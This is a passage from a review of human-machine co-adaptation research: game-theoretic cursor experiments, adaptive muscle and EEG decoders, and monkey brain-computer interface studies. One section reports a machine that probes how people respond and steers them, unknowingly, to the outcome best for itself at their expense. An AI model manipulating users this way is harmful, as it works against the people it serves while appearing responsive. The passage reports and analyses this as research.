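In one experiment the machine used gradient descent, which for this cost means moving *m* a fixed fraction of the way towards *h* at every step. Each person was tested with seven adaptation rates in random order. At a rate of 0, *m* stayed at −0.2, and at a rate of 1 it copied *h* immediately. With the slowest machine, people's typical positions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium, and with the fastest, from the equilibrium in which the person leads. According to the table, the fastest machine cuts the person's cost by almost half without raising the machine's cost.

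This probably happens because people look for the shortest bar by moving a little and watching how it changes. If the machine is slow, they see only the effect of their own movement, but if it is fast, they also see the effect of its reaction, so they allow for the reaction without knowing there is one.

The result is hard to reconcile with models in which the user and the decoder both descend their own gradients. In those models, learning rates determine whether the pair settles but not where. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the same would have been true of their game if people had also used gradient descent. But the volunteers settled at different points depending on the machine's learning rate, so they must have been doing something else.

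A follow-up study, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), supports the explanation about watching and reacting. It simulated a person who tries a small move, lets the machine react for ten steps and only then judges the result. As the machine sped up, the simulated person shifted from one equilibrium to the other, as real people did.

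The same team also ran the game with two-dimensional movements and two kinds of display, with 30 people in each version. One display was a circle whose size showed the current cost. The other was a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show the cost at each nearby position. Faster machines again moved people towards the equilibrium in which the human leads. But people with the grid generally ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them.

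So people with more information did worse, and Isa and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The grid showed the costs of nearby positions assuming that the machine's action stayed the same. That was nearly true when the machine was slow, but when it was fast, the lighter dots could mislead people who followed them.

Part of the grid's effect may be due to the machine's speed, since a slower machine pushes people towards the Nash equilibrium anyway. The circle version ran at 60 samples a second and the grid version at 24, and the machine apparently took one step per sample. At an adaptation rate of 0.01, it would have needed about 1.8 seconds to close two thirds of a gap in the circle version and 4.6 seconds in the grid version.

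### Predicting people and steering them

In another of Chasnov's experiments, the machine estimated how people would respond to it. It ran trials in pairs and added a small constant to *m* in one trial of each pair. It divided the change in the person's position by the change in *m* to estimate the person's response, then adopted the rule that minimised its own cost given that response. People responded differently to the new rule, and the cycle repeated ten times.

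The theory predicts that the person will gain at this machine's expense. When the rule is *m* = *h*, a person's best response to a rise in *m* is to lower *h* by a fifth as much. A smaller *h* lowers the machine's cost, so raising *m* now looks more worthwhile, and the machine's best rule steepens to *m* = 1.17*h*. But a steeper rule also gives the person more influence over *m*, and the person does best when *m* is high. If the cycle continues until both sides' predictions are right, the slope reaches 1.35. The person's cost falls from 0.08 to 0.06, and the machine's more than doubles.

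The data only partly support this. The slopes moved significantly towards the predicted values, but the shift in people's positions was not significant. Costs moved in the person's favour. A machine that accurately predicts a person and optimises against that prediction can do worse than if it had copied them.

The remaining machine did much better for itself, and it did not model the person at all. It worked like this:

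1. The machine follows a rule *m* = *Lh*, starting with *L* = 1. The person can therefore choose only among points on a line, and every such line passes through *h* = *m* = 0, which is the best outcome for the machine.
2. It runs one trial with *L* and another with a slightly different slope, and compares its own cost in the two.
3. It changes *L* in whichever direction lowered its cost, and starts again.

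When *L* is 1, the person's best point on the line is *h* = 0.2. It falls to about 0.13 when *L* is 0.8 and about 0.06 when *L* is 0.6, while the machine's cost falls from 0.02 to 0.009 and then to 0.002. When *L* reaches 5/11, the person's best point is exactly 0.

If a person at zero moves slightly to the right, the movement itself adds to their cost at a rate of 2/15. It also raises *m*, and each unit of *m* lowers the cost by 22/75. With *L* at 5/11, these two effects cancel and only the squared terms remain, so the bar grows whichever way the person moves, and they do best to stay at zero. The person's cost has risen from 0.08 to 0.096, even though every response along the way was the best one available.

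The volunteers behaved much as this predicts. Over ten pairs of trials, their positions shifted from the person-led equilibrium to the machine's optimum. The machine's final costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, though its slope had not quite reached 5/11. The harm to people was modest, and they were still better off than at the Nash equilibrium. More importantly, the machine needed no estimate of what people were trying to minimise, and the bar they saw was accurate throughout.

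In principle, a participant who understood what was happening could have resisted by accepting a taller bar for a few trials and responding so that the machine's cost rose whenever it lowered *L*. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on indefinitely, but they saw no sign of this in practice. The participants could not see *m*, had no reason to suspect that the rule was changing, and finished within 15 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can steer people who are unaware of it, but not how well this would work on people who know.

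Because the researchers gave people a goal, defined by a cost function, they can say that people ended up worse off by that standard. If people had brought their own goals, an observer who saw them settle at zero could not have told whether the machine had steered them there or they had come to prefer it. But an experiment that assigns the goal can't detect a change in what people want.

### The same method in the person's service

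A machine can also use this kind of probing to learn what is best for the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, had people keep a circle small. Its size depended on ½*h*² + ½*m*², so the best outcome was zero for both *h* and *m*. The machine could observe only people's actions, not the formula or the circle's size.

Suppose the machine's current guess is that *m* should be 0.6. While it holds *m* there, the person's best choice is *h* = 0. In the next trial, the machine lets *m* vary one for one with the person's movement, so that *m* = *h* + 0.6. The person finds that moving to −0.3 makes the circle smaller, because it brings *m* down to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess. The next round gives 0.15, and after ten rounds the guess is below 0.001.

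The team tested this on 140 people in four versions of the game, in which the person and the machine each moved in one or two dimensions. The machine's guess converged on the person's optimum in all four versions, much as it had in simulation. The team excluded anyone who failed five attempts at a practice trial with the same instructions, so the result applies to people who can find the smallest circle.

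The helpful machine and the steering machine both vary a rule and measure the person's response. The steering machine keeps whichever changes lower its own objective function, while the helpful one moves its rule to wherever the person's responses have pushed it. A user would have trouble telling which kind they had, because in both cases the machine reacts to them and the display is accurate. A machine that adapts to a person therefore does not necessarily serve that person. Whether it does depends on what the machine is minimising, which cannot be inferred from how closely it adapts.

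Isa and colleagues call the assigned cost function a key limitation. They suggest trying the algorithm on exoskeletons next, because people are known to walk in ways that save energy and researchers can measure energy use from breathing. They say the algorithm would still run on a robot that helps with everyday tasks, but researchers would have no known optimum to compare its result with.

The more usual approach is to estimate the person's cost function and then act on the estimate. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that does this while helping people move their wrists. Twenty people alternated between trials with and without its help. For one representative participant, the robot's estimates settled in about 20 seconds. Such estimates are useful for control, but they describe how the person behaves with that robot's help,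 which may differ from what the person was trying to achieve.

### A muscle interface that keeps retraining

In 2026, Madduri's team published an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that comes closer to a BCI. Fourteen people each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscle activity to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably around the screen. Each person did sixteen five-minute trials. The decoder started every trial with random weights, so people had little control at first.

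About every twenty seconds, the software used the latest data to calculate which decoder weights would have worked best, with a penalty for large weights. The intention label in this calculation was a velocity pointing straight from the cursor to the target. The software then moved the slow decoder a quarter of the way to the calculated weights, or the fast decoder three quarters of the way. Madduri combined these two rates with two penalty sizes and two sets of starting weights, and each person did all eight conditions twice.

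Tracking improved substantially within the five minutes, without any separate calibration, and the starting weights made no detectable difference. The learning rate did matter, as tracking improved significantly more with the slow decoder than with the fast one. This agrees with the models and with earlier experiments on other interfaces. Madduri suggests that a slow decoder is less affected by random fluctuations in muscle activity. In pilot tests, a decoder that moved halfway at each update did about as well as the slow one, so the results on learning rate show only that very fast updating does harm.

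This need not contradict Chasnov's result that people do better with a fast machine. Chasnov's fastest machine instantly applied one fixed rule, *m* = *h*, so to the person it was as predictable as a fixed decoder. Madduri's fast decoder kept changing the rule itself. People can apparently make good use of a machine that reacts quickly, but have more trouble when the rule it follows changes quickly.

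A higher penalty made the decoder weights smaller, but users tracked about as well. With smaller weights, the cursor moves as fast as before only if the user produces more muscle activity or activity that fits the decoder better. Madduri reports that the penalty did influence users' effort, and that people differed in how they traded cursor speed against effort. This agrees with the game model, which predicts that users compensate when the decoder does less.

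Accuracy was equal partly because Madduri used pilot tests to choose two penalties that would not affect tracking error. This does not undermine the effect on effort, but engineers cannot learn from the experiment how far the penalty could rise before accuracy suffers.

A setting that shifts work onto the user without changing the score is bad for someone who is tired, and nobody would notice it from the score. In rehabilitation, the extra work might be the goal. Samuel Burden, one of the senior researchers, told Gillam that an interface could be designed to bring out muscle activity that is hard to command or explain in words.

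### Whether the users changed

Madduri reports several kinds of evidence that users adapted along with the decoder. In all fourteen people, muscle tuning differed between the first and last thirty seconds of a trial. These differences shrank over the session, as if people were settling on a strategy. Tracking was also better in the second block of eight trials than in the first, under the same conditions.

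To study the users' side in more detail, Madduri estimated an encoder for each twenty-second stretch between decoder updates. Each encoder was a linear fit that predicted the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in both. When Madduri passed the predicted signals through the decoder, they accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the cursor's velocity. The encoders changed less within a trial when the decoder adapted quickly. Madduri suggests that the decoder may have been changing too quickly for people to adapt to it.

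Waggoner objects that these fits describe the user and the decoder jointly and do not isolate how the user adapts. With a single signal *u* and a single error *x*, the fitted encoder is the sum of *ux* divided by the sum of *x*². Suppose someone responds with 1.2*x* half the time and 0.8*x* the other half, over the same spread of errors. The fit gives 1, as it would for someone who always responds with *x*.

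That example and Waggoner's proof both concern a changing user who looks constant. Madduri's fits did change, so Waggoner's other worry, that a constant user can appear to change, is more relevant. This could happen here because muscles can only contract so hard, so they cannot respond linearly to every error. Suppose a user's response equals the error up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. The fitted encoder is 0.6 if the errors are 1 and 2, but 1 if they are 0.5 and 1. The fit therefore rises as tracking improves and errors shrink, even though the user has not changed.

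This would also explain the effect of the fast decoder. Tracking improved less with it, so errors would have shrunk less and the fits would have changed less, whether or not participants learned anything. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it may well not have. Madduri randomised the order of the conditions, so there is little doubt that the decoder's speed caused the difference in the fits, but there is dispute about what that difference means.

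The improvement between blocks is harder to attribute to the decoder, which went back to one of two sets of starting weights at the beginning of every trial and so carried nothing over from one block to the next. The improvement most likely came from the people, so it seems safe to say that they learned something over the session. How the decoder's speed affected their learning is much less certain.

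Waggoner's main remedy, adding small random changes to the decoder, should work because the changes don't depend on anything the user has done, so any consistent reaction to them must come from the user. For example, the decoder could occasionally push the cursor a centimetre to the left, and researchers could measure the muscle activity that follows. If people correct the same push, from the same position, more strongly in the last minute than in the first, their way of responding has changed. The pushes would have to be small enough not to spoil control, so researchers would need many of them to average out the noise.

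Waggoner also suggests fitting a model in which the user has hidden internal states, with limits on how these can evolve, or running longer experiments that restart the decoder less often. Longer runs would help to separate passing adjustments from lasting ones, but fewer restarts would weaken the comparison between blocks, which is informative because the decoder started afresh each time.

Chasnov's predicting machine already used a probe of this kind when it added a constant to *m* and measured how far people moved in response. The estimates did not differ significantly from the theory's predictions, so probing seems to work, at least in a one-dimensional task with a computer mouse. A machine can also learn to steer someone this way, because measuring how a user responds to small changes provides most of what is needed to exploit those responses.

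### Fixed and refitted classifiers in EEG

In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) looked for changes in the brain itself. They recorded EEG from 21 people who had never used a BCI. Each person used one of three classifiers, decoders that choose between categories, in this case resting and trying to move. The sessions consisted of sixteen blocks of twenty trials.

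Seven people used a fixed classifier that relied on a natural signal. When someone imagines moving the right hand, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles a second weakens over the left side of the brain, and the classifier measured this at one electrode. Another seven used a fixed classifier that required the same weakening at the top of the head, where imagining foot movements or concentrating tends to strengthen the rhythm. The researchers told this second group to try to move a tail on the screen and find out for themselves what worked. The last seven used an adaptive classifier with electrodes all over the head, and the software retrained it after every block on the activity it had just recorded.

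All three groups scored better by the end. To see whether brain activity had also changed, Iwama and colleagues compressed the recordings into three dimensions. They measured how far apart resting and trying were along the direction relevant to the classifier, and how well the two lined up with that direction. With the natural fixed classifier, both measures improved. With the unnatural one, alignment improved, but the increase in separation was not significant. With the adaptive classifier, neither measure changed significantly. They conclude that the adaptive group's scores rose mainly because the classifier had adapted to the people.

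This fits Madduri's finding that users' fitted encoders changed less when the decoder adapted quickly. The pattern makes intuitive sense, because someone whose score keeps rising has little reason to try anything different, and a decoder that keeps changing is hard to learn. If this pattern holds generally, designers can partly choose how much a user changes, and an interface that adapts completely to its user may leave the user unskilled.

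The evidence for the null result is weak, though. With seven people in a group, the test can reach the usual threshold only if at least six of them change in the same direction, so it would have missed a change in four or five people. Adaptation was also not the only difference between the classifiers, since the fixed ones used one region and the adaptive one used the whole head. The researchers also measured the adaptive group's brain activity relative to a classifier they had just refitted to that activity. If the activity had shifted, the refitting could have hidden much of the shift.

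Joint-learning training for EEG users falls between these extremes. The classifier adapts gradually or only occasionally, so that people have something stable to practise against. Iwama and colleagues had no group trained this way. The best support comes from research on implants, where Dadarlat and colleagues report that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts learning, while occasional adaptation produces signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder. The benefits for EEG users may still be limited, because many of the first-time users in the study mentioned earlier could not achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder.

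How long any of these changes last is unknown. In Iwama's case, this is because the researchers deliberately kept each session under two hours, so that any unnatural reorganisation they caused in healthy people's brains would be reversible. They say that people might need several days of training to become skilled with the unnatural classifier in particular.

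## Recordings from monkeys learning to use implanted interfaces

Monkeys with electrodes in the motor cortex can practise with one interface for weeks, whereas the volunteers in the EEG and muscle experiments had a couple of hours at most. When a monkey moves its arm, tens of millions of neurons take part and researchers record perhaps a hundred, so they can't say which changes in activity caused a change in the movement. This is easier to work out in a BCI, because only the recorded neurons move the cursor, through a formula the researchers wrote. Orsborn and Carmena (2013) point out in *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* that experimenters choose the input neurons, the mapping, the thing that moves and the feedback.

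If researchers keep the decoder fixed and the electrodes keep picking up the same neurons, any lasting improvement must come from the animal. Researchers can also take activity recorded with one decoder and calculate where a different decoder would have sent the cursor. They can't do either with an arm. With an implanted interface, they know the decoder exactly but still have to infer the encoder.

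### Learning a decoder that stays the same

In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) gave two macaques a decoder and did not change it afterwards. The monkeys first used an arm to move a cursor from the centre of a circle to one of eight targets around it. The researchers fitted a linear decoder that predicted shoulder and elbow angles from neural activity, then restrained the arm and let the decoder drive the cursor. The implants picked up 75 to 100 neurons a day, but the decoder used only those that the researchers could recognise from day to day by the shape and timing of their pulses. There were 15 of these neurons in one monkey and 10 in the other.

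The cursor meandered at first. In the monkey using 15 neurons, performance levelled off after day 8 and held until the experiment ended on day 19. Once performance had levelled off, the monkey was accurate from the first minutes of each session, so it was evidently recalling the skill rather than relearning it. The neurons' tuning also settled, and 14 of the 15 showed no significant change in preferred direction (the direction for which a neuron fires most) from day 9 to day 19. Ganguly and Carmena call this stable set of tunings a cortical map. The monkey seems to have used most or all of the map, because disconnecting three neurons at random cut accuracy by more than half.

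The researchers then tried a scrambled decoder, which randomly reassigned the weights among 41 neurons and so could no longer predict arm movements. Within three days the monkey was hitting about 94 per cent of targets with it. The motor cortex can therefore learn a mapping unrelated to natural movement if the mapping stays the same for long enough. By comparison, Iwama's volunteers had less than two hours with their unnatural EEG classifier.

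A much smaller change to the decoder impaired the monkeys' control of the cursor more. The researchers refitted the decoder to a new set of arm movements, and control got worse even though the new version predicted arm movements about as well as the old one. Control recovered as soon as the researchers restored the old decoder.

Suppose neurons A and B always fire at the same rate during arm movements. A decoder that gives A a weight of 1 and ignores B then predicts those movements as well as one that gives each neuron a weight of 0.5. A monkey using the first decoder can learn to move the cursor by firing A alone. With the second decoder, the same activity moves the cursor half as far. The two decoders are equivalent only for the activity the monkey produced before it started learning.

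When Ganguly and Carmena refitted the decoder every day, performance varied from day to day and no stable map formed. A monkey can learn a second decoder while keeping its map for the first, but the new decoder has to stay the same from day to day. One monkey practised daily with both its old decoder and a new one, with the colour of the targets showing which was in use. By the fourth day it hit at least 97 per cent of targets with either decoder. Nine of the 15 neurons had different tuning under the two decoders, and the old map did not change.

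Lebedev (2017), in a commentary with the same title, finds the learning very convincing but is less convinced by the account of what the neurons did. The main problem is that a neuron's preferred direction in a BCI depends heavily on the decoder. If the decoder moves the cursor right whenever neuron A fires, A's firing will correlate with rightward movement even if A fires at random, and an analyst who compares the two will conclude that A is tuned to rightward movement.

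Correlations between neurons complicate this further. Suppose neuron A pushes the cursor right and neuron B pushes it up. If they fire independently, A appears to prefer right. If B starts firing in step with A, the cursor moves diagonally whenever A fires, and A's preferred direction appears to have turned by 45 degrees. The brain's activity has changed, because the two neurons now fire together, but A itself may not have changed.

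Lebedev also objects to the time windows used to measure tuning. The decoder combined ten successive bins of 100 milliseconds, each with its own weights, while Ganguly and Carmena measured tuning over 200 milliseconds or two seconds. The short window covers a fifth of the activity the decoder used. The long one covers a winding path early in training and a nearly straight one later, so tuning could appear to change because the path did. Lebedev adds that the monkeys might have been pressing against the arm restraint in different directions, and that the paper mentions muscle recordings but does not show enough of them to rule this out.

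Ganguly and Carmena had anticipated part of this. They also measured tuning against the cursor's actual moment-to-moment movements and found that it still changed during learning. More importantly, their main behavioural results don't depend on measuring tuning. The monkeys improved with a fixed decoder, started each day where they had left off, learned to use scrambled weights, and got worse when the weights changed. It is safe to say that the monkeys did the adapting. How they did it is less clear. The 10 or 15 neurons were also chosen because they were unusually stable, which makes this a more favourable case than most implants offer.

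### When the decoder adapts as well

Outside such experiments, neurons drop out of the recording and a fixed decoder gradually stops working. Adaptive decoders were already in use by 2002, when Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz reported that monkeys' neurons changed their preferred directions while the animals used one to control a three-dimensional cursor. Lebedev cites this as an earlier case of the changes that Ganguly and Carmena saw. The objection about tuning is stronger for experiments with adaptive decoders, because measured preferred directions can change when the decoder's weights change.

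Updating a decoder while the monkey uses it can quickly improve performance. *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation on Intermediate Time-Scales* (2012) reports this effect with updates at intermediate intervals, regardless of the decoder's starting weights. Madduri later found much the same with muscle signals, where the starting weights made no detectable difference. It is harder to establish whether a monkey can build a lasting skill while the decoder keeps being adjusted.

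Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, found that a monkey's neurons can form a stable map while the decoder is also adapting. Dadarlat and colleagues, who include Orsborn, rely partly on this experiment in their comparison of occasional decoder updates with daily retraining. They report that the map formed even though the recorded signals gradually drifted, and that the neurons' relation to movement changed less than it does when a monkey learns a fixed decoder. So both the monkey and the decoder adapted, and the decoder's changes reduced how much the monkey had to adapt.

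Dadarlat and colleagues cite similar results from electrodes laid on the surface of the brain, which record the summed activity of many neurons. These signals drift less than those of single neurons. When the weights were updated occasionally, users again showed signs of skill comparable to those seen with fixed weights. Over long training, control that was at first spread across several brain areas became concentrated in a small region.

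Complete daily retraining has the opposite effect, but its frequency may not be the only reason, because the schedules also differ in how much of the old decoder they keep. An occasional update starts from the weights the monkey already knows, while complete retraining discards them and often changes some of the neurons it uses. A decoder that changed by 1 per cent every hour might be easier to learn than one replaced every week. The difficulty of the task also matters. *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control*, a review, notes that if a task is simple enough, a monkey can learn a new decoder within a day, so daily retraining does little harm. In harder tasks, performance varies from day to day and the skill never consolidates.

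An adaptive decoder may also change what the monkey learns, because it removes some of the errors the monkey would otherwise learn from. When the cursor goes off course, the brain has to work out which neurons were responsible, a task called the credit assignment problem. Its first solution seems to be crude. Dadarlat and colleagues report that when experimenters alter the decoder's weights for only some neurons, early changes mostly affect the whole population, and changes specific to those neurons emerge over days. Eventually, neurons that drive the cursor behave differently from neighbours that don't. Some of this learning may depend on sleep.

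In *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations*, Rajeswaran, Payeur and colleagues (2024) analysed motor cortex activity in monkeys that practised for days with a decoder that adapted to improve or maintain their performance. Information about the task became concentrated in fewer neurons over time, which did not happen with fixed decoders. It also ended up in activity patterns that accounted for little of the population's total variation. Results from an artificial neural network trained in a similar way suggested that the adaptive decoder contributed to this. In the thesis *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*, Rajeswaran (2026) interprets the effect as a change in credit assignment.

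Once a few neurons are enough for the task and the decoder corrects the remaining errors, the brain plausibly gets little information about what the other neurons could contribute. It is unclear whether this is bad for the user. Relying on a few neurons might take less effort to maintain, or it might fail suddenly when an electrode loses one of them. But two users with the same score can have learned different things because one had more help from the decoder. Iwama's EEG results suggested that people who use an adaptive classifier might hardly change. The monkeys with an adaptive decoder, which had days instead of hours, did change, but differently from monkeys with a fixed decoder.

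### What a monkey can learn in a day

Because neurons are connected, their firing rates tend to rise and fall together. A population of 90 neurons therefore ordinarily produces only a small part of the enormous variety of patterns that would be possible if each neuron fired independently. The space occupied by the patterns it ordinarily produces is called the neural manifold. If two neurons always fire at the same rate, for example, every pattern they produce lies on a single line in a graph of their two firing rates.

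Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used this to predict which decoders monkeys could learn. They recorded 85 to 91 units (an electrode's signal, which may come from more than one neuron) in each of two macaques. Each morning they identified ten patterns of shared activity that captured most of the ways in which the units varied together. Their decoder worked in two steps, first reducing the units' activity to the strengths of these ten patterns and then converting the ten strengths into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. Once the monkey was using it well, the researchers altered one step or the other:

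- In a within-manifold change, they altered how the ten patterns moved the cursor. The monkey could still reach every target with patterns it already produced, but had to match them to different directions.
- In an outside-manifold change, they altered how the units contributed to the ten patterns. To regain good control, the monkey had to make the units vary together in new ways.

For the two neurons that always fire together, a decoder that adds their firing rates works well. Reversing the decoder's sign is a within-manifold change, because the monkey can fire both neurons more where it used to fire them less. Subtracting one rate from the other is an outside-manifold change, because the result is zero for every pattern the monkey has produced, and the cursor won't move until the neurons fire at different rates. The decoder changes in the experiments were less extreme and left the monkeys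 with some control.

On average, the monkeys regained good control in the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes but remained impaired in the 54 with outside-manifold changes. When they returned to the original decoder after within-manifold sessions, they briefly made errors, as people do when they take off distorting glasses. They made no such errors after outside-manifold sessions, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing in them.

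The outside-manifold decoders could have been harder for some other reason, so Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds of decoder disrupted performance equally at first, lay equally far from the original decoder and required similar changes in the preferred directions of single units. The monkeys hardly moved their hands with either kind. The choice of ten patterns was somewhat arbitrary, since the best number on a given day ranged from 4 to 16, but ten did nearly as well as the best number on almost every day.

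In *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* (Armenta Salas and Helms Tillery, 2016), two monkeys controlled a cursor through an interface that was changed in one of two ways. One change rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees. The other took a few pairs of neurons that tended to fire together and reassigned one neuron in each pair to push the cursor at right angles to the direction it had pushed before. The monkeys made larger errors after the reassignment than after the rotation, and needed more trials to recover.

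Even inside the manifold, monkeys did not find the best solution. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, analysed 48 within-manifold experiments with three monkeys and compared the recordings with three possible strategies. In realignment, the monkey produces whatever patterns best suit the new decoder, including ones it has never used. In rescaling, it strengthens the patterns that the new decoder weights less and weakens those it weights more. In reassociation, it keeps the same set of patterns but uses them for different targets, which is the re-aiming that Dadarlat and colleagues describe.

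The recordings matched reassociation, because after learning the monkeys produced almost the same collection of neural activity patterns as before. These patterns move the cursor more slowly through the new decoder. In one experiment, a monkey hit every target with the original decoder, in an average of 0.88 seconds. With the new decoder, it hit only 18 per cent at first. After practice it hit them all again, but took 1.88 seconds. Across the experiments, the monkeys improved mostly by steering more accurately, not by moving faster. Golub and colleagues also found a slight tendency towards realignment in the sessions where the monkeys improved most, so the monkeys were probably not strictly limited to the old collection.

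Valerio Mante, a neuroscientist who did not take part, offers an explanation for this surprising result in the Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018). If the motor cortex works like a machine that runs through a fixed sequence from whatever starting point it gets, then changing the starting point is easier than rebuilding the machine. Alternatively, a monkey that hits every target may have little reason to look for something better, though faster hits presumably bring more juice. The experiments do not fully establish whether the monkeys were unable to do better or had no need to.

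In 2019, Oby and colleagues reported that monkeys developed new patterns of neural activity over several days of training on decoders that required unfamiliar patterns. The University of Pittsburgh's announcement, *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes When Mastering a New Skill*, describes the link between the new patterns and the new ability as causal, which is fair because the decoder specifies which patterns move the cursor. The finding also helps explain why the scrambled decoder in Ganguly and Carmena's experiment took days to learn, since it may well have required patterns outside the manifold.

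So the manifold limits what a brain can learn within hours more than what it can learn within a week. A paralysed participant in *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* showed little change over weeks, but had only delayed feedback and no altered decoder to learn. An engineer who wants an interface to work on the first day has to fit it to the neural patterns the user already has. An engineer who can wait has more freedom, but has to keep the decoder steady while the user learns. In terms of the earlier models, a user's learning rate depends on the direction of the decoder update, and may be high for some directions and close to zero for others.

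### Traces of an earlier decoder

The slowness of deeper changes may protect existing skills. Aaron Batista, who worked on the manifold experiments, said that learning entails forgetting and that the brain might be reluctant to let go of things (*Brains Cling to Old Habits When Learning New Tricks*, *Nautilus*). But monkeys can learn a new decoder without losing an old one, and Losey, Hennig and colleagues investigated how they do this in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (2024).

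In 43 sessions, three monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one over several hundred trials, and then went back to the familiar one. The researchers calculated how well the neural activity from the two periods with the familiar decoder would have worked with the new one. The activity from the second period would have worked better. This didn't benefit the monkeys at the time, because the new decoder was no longer connected.

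A hypothetical example with two neurons shows how the old skill survives. The familiar decoder moves the cursor by the firing rate of neuron A, and the new one by the rate of neuron B. Before learning the new decoder, the monkey moves the cursor one unit by producing a rate of 1 in A and 0 in B. Afterwards it produces 1 in A and 0.4 in B. The cursor still moves one unit with the familiar decoder, but the same activity would now move it 0.4 units with the new one, and this difference is the memory trace. With about 90 units controlling a cursor that moves in only two dimensions, activity can change in many ways that don't affect the cursor under the familiar decoder. Losey and colleagues found most of the trace in changes of this kind.

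The trace was positive for only 218 of the 344 combinations of session and target, and it was not significant in one of the monkeys, which also learned least. It was larger where the monkey had learned more, as one would expect of a memory but not of random drift. It lasted to the end of the longest sessions, but nobody measured it the next day. The phenomenon is probably not peculiar to BCIs, since Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, had found a comparable effect in monkeys that learned to reach with an arm against a sideways force. The monkeys' neural activity before each movement shifted during learning, and Losey and colleagues note that the shift remained after the force was removed.

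This matters for the question of who has adapted, because going back to an old decoder does not restore the user's earlier neural activity. The monkeys' scores returned nearly to their earlier level, but their activity took a different path back from the one it had taken during learning and settled into a new pattern. Many experiments, including Madduri's, give each person several decoders in turn. Even if every score recovers between conditions, the encoder that researchers fit in the fourth condition may still reflect effects of the third. Randomising the order balances these effects across people but does not remove them from any one person's data.

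### What the monkey was aiming for

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the target and rewarded the monkey, usually with juice, for reaching it, so they have good grounds for assuming what the monkey wanted. They use that assumption to infer other things, such as where the monkey was aiming or what it believed about the machine.

Even when the goal is known, what the monkey was trying to do at a given moment is open to interpretation. Ganguly and Carmena calculated neurons' preferred directions twice, once from the direction of the target and once from the cursor's actual path, which often curved. The two results differed by 67 degrees for one neuron (29 and 96 degrees) and by 82 degrees for another (352 and 74 degrees). Which result to use depends on whether the monkey was trying to move the cursor straight to the target or along the path it took.

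Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, tried to estimate what monkeys believed about the decoder. Visual feedback arrives late, so a monkey steering a cursor has to predict the cursor's current position from the commands it has already issued. To do this, it needs an internal model, the brain's own version of how the cursor responds to its activity. The researchers assumed that the monkey always aimed straight for the target from where it believed the cursor to be, and searched for the internal model that best fitted its neural activity under that assumption. The mismatch between this model and the real decoder explained roughly 65 per cent of the monkeys' movement errors. Many movements that looked badly aimed were therefore reasonable given the monkey's internal model.

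The method works only because the researchers know the monkey's goal. A monkey that keeps sending the cursor to the left of the target may be wrong about the decoder or may want something to the left. The same ambiguity arose in Merel and colleagues' simulation when the decoder's labels contained a constant error. Here the researchers can choose the first explanation because the monkey gets juice only at the target. A person using an interface at home might have both mistaken beliefs about the decoder and goals that nobody else knows, and recordings of this kind would not be enough to tell them apart.

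In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025) came close to testing whether recording from areas that plan movements captures the goal itself more directly. Two monkeys saw a target in one corner of a virtual cube, waited after it disappeared and then moved a cursor there using neural activity alone. For 300 trials the researchers rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees, so the monkeys had to learn to aim to one side. They recorded from the motor cortex, a neighbouring area involved in planning and a parietal area further back, which combines vision with plans for reaching.

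During the wait, before there was any movement to correct, activity in the frontal and parietal areas shifted towards the new aim. It reflected the adapted command better than the movement the monkey saw on the screen. This was true even of neurons not connected to the decoder, including parietal neurons in sessions when the whole parietal area was disconnected. The link between changes in planning and changes in the movement that followed was stronger in the frontal areas.

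The targets and the juice reward stayed the same throughout, so there is no reason to think that the monkeys' goals changed. Yet anyone who took the planned direction as the goal would have been wrong by up to 30 degrees, because the monkeys had adapted to the machine. This is evidence against the idea that an interface can avoid the problem of intention simply by reading the brain at an earlier stage. The evidence is limited, since this was a quick adjustment to a simple rotation, and other neurons may well represent the target separately from the aim. But someone would need to know the target to find those neurons for a decoder.

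Researchers also build the goal into the decoder. Armenta Salas and Helms Tillery calibrated theirs while the monkeys kept their hands still and watched a cursor move to each target by itself. They fitted each neuron's preferred direction to the direction of the target. Once the monkeys had control, the software mixed in a small pull towards the target, weighted at 8 per cent for one monkey and 0.8 per cent for the other.

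A decoder can rely less on the target if it is told only whether it did well. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Provide Stable Brain-Machine Interface Control Despite Neural Input Reorganization*, two marmosets controlled a robot arm through a decoder that started with random weights and learned from a good-or-bad signal, without anyone specifying the correct movement. It soon worked accurately, and it recovered when the experimenters suddenly removed or added large numbers of neurons. But the robot had only two possible actions, so a signal that one was bad also revealed that the other was right. With a thousand possible actions, the same signal would give much less information. In either case, something outside the decoder has to judge what counts as good.

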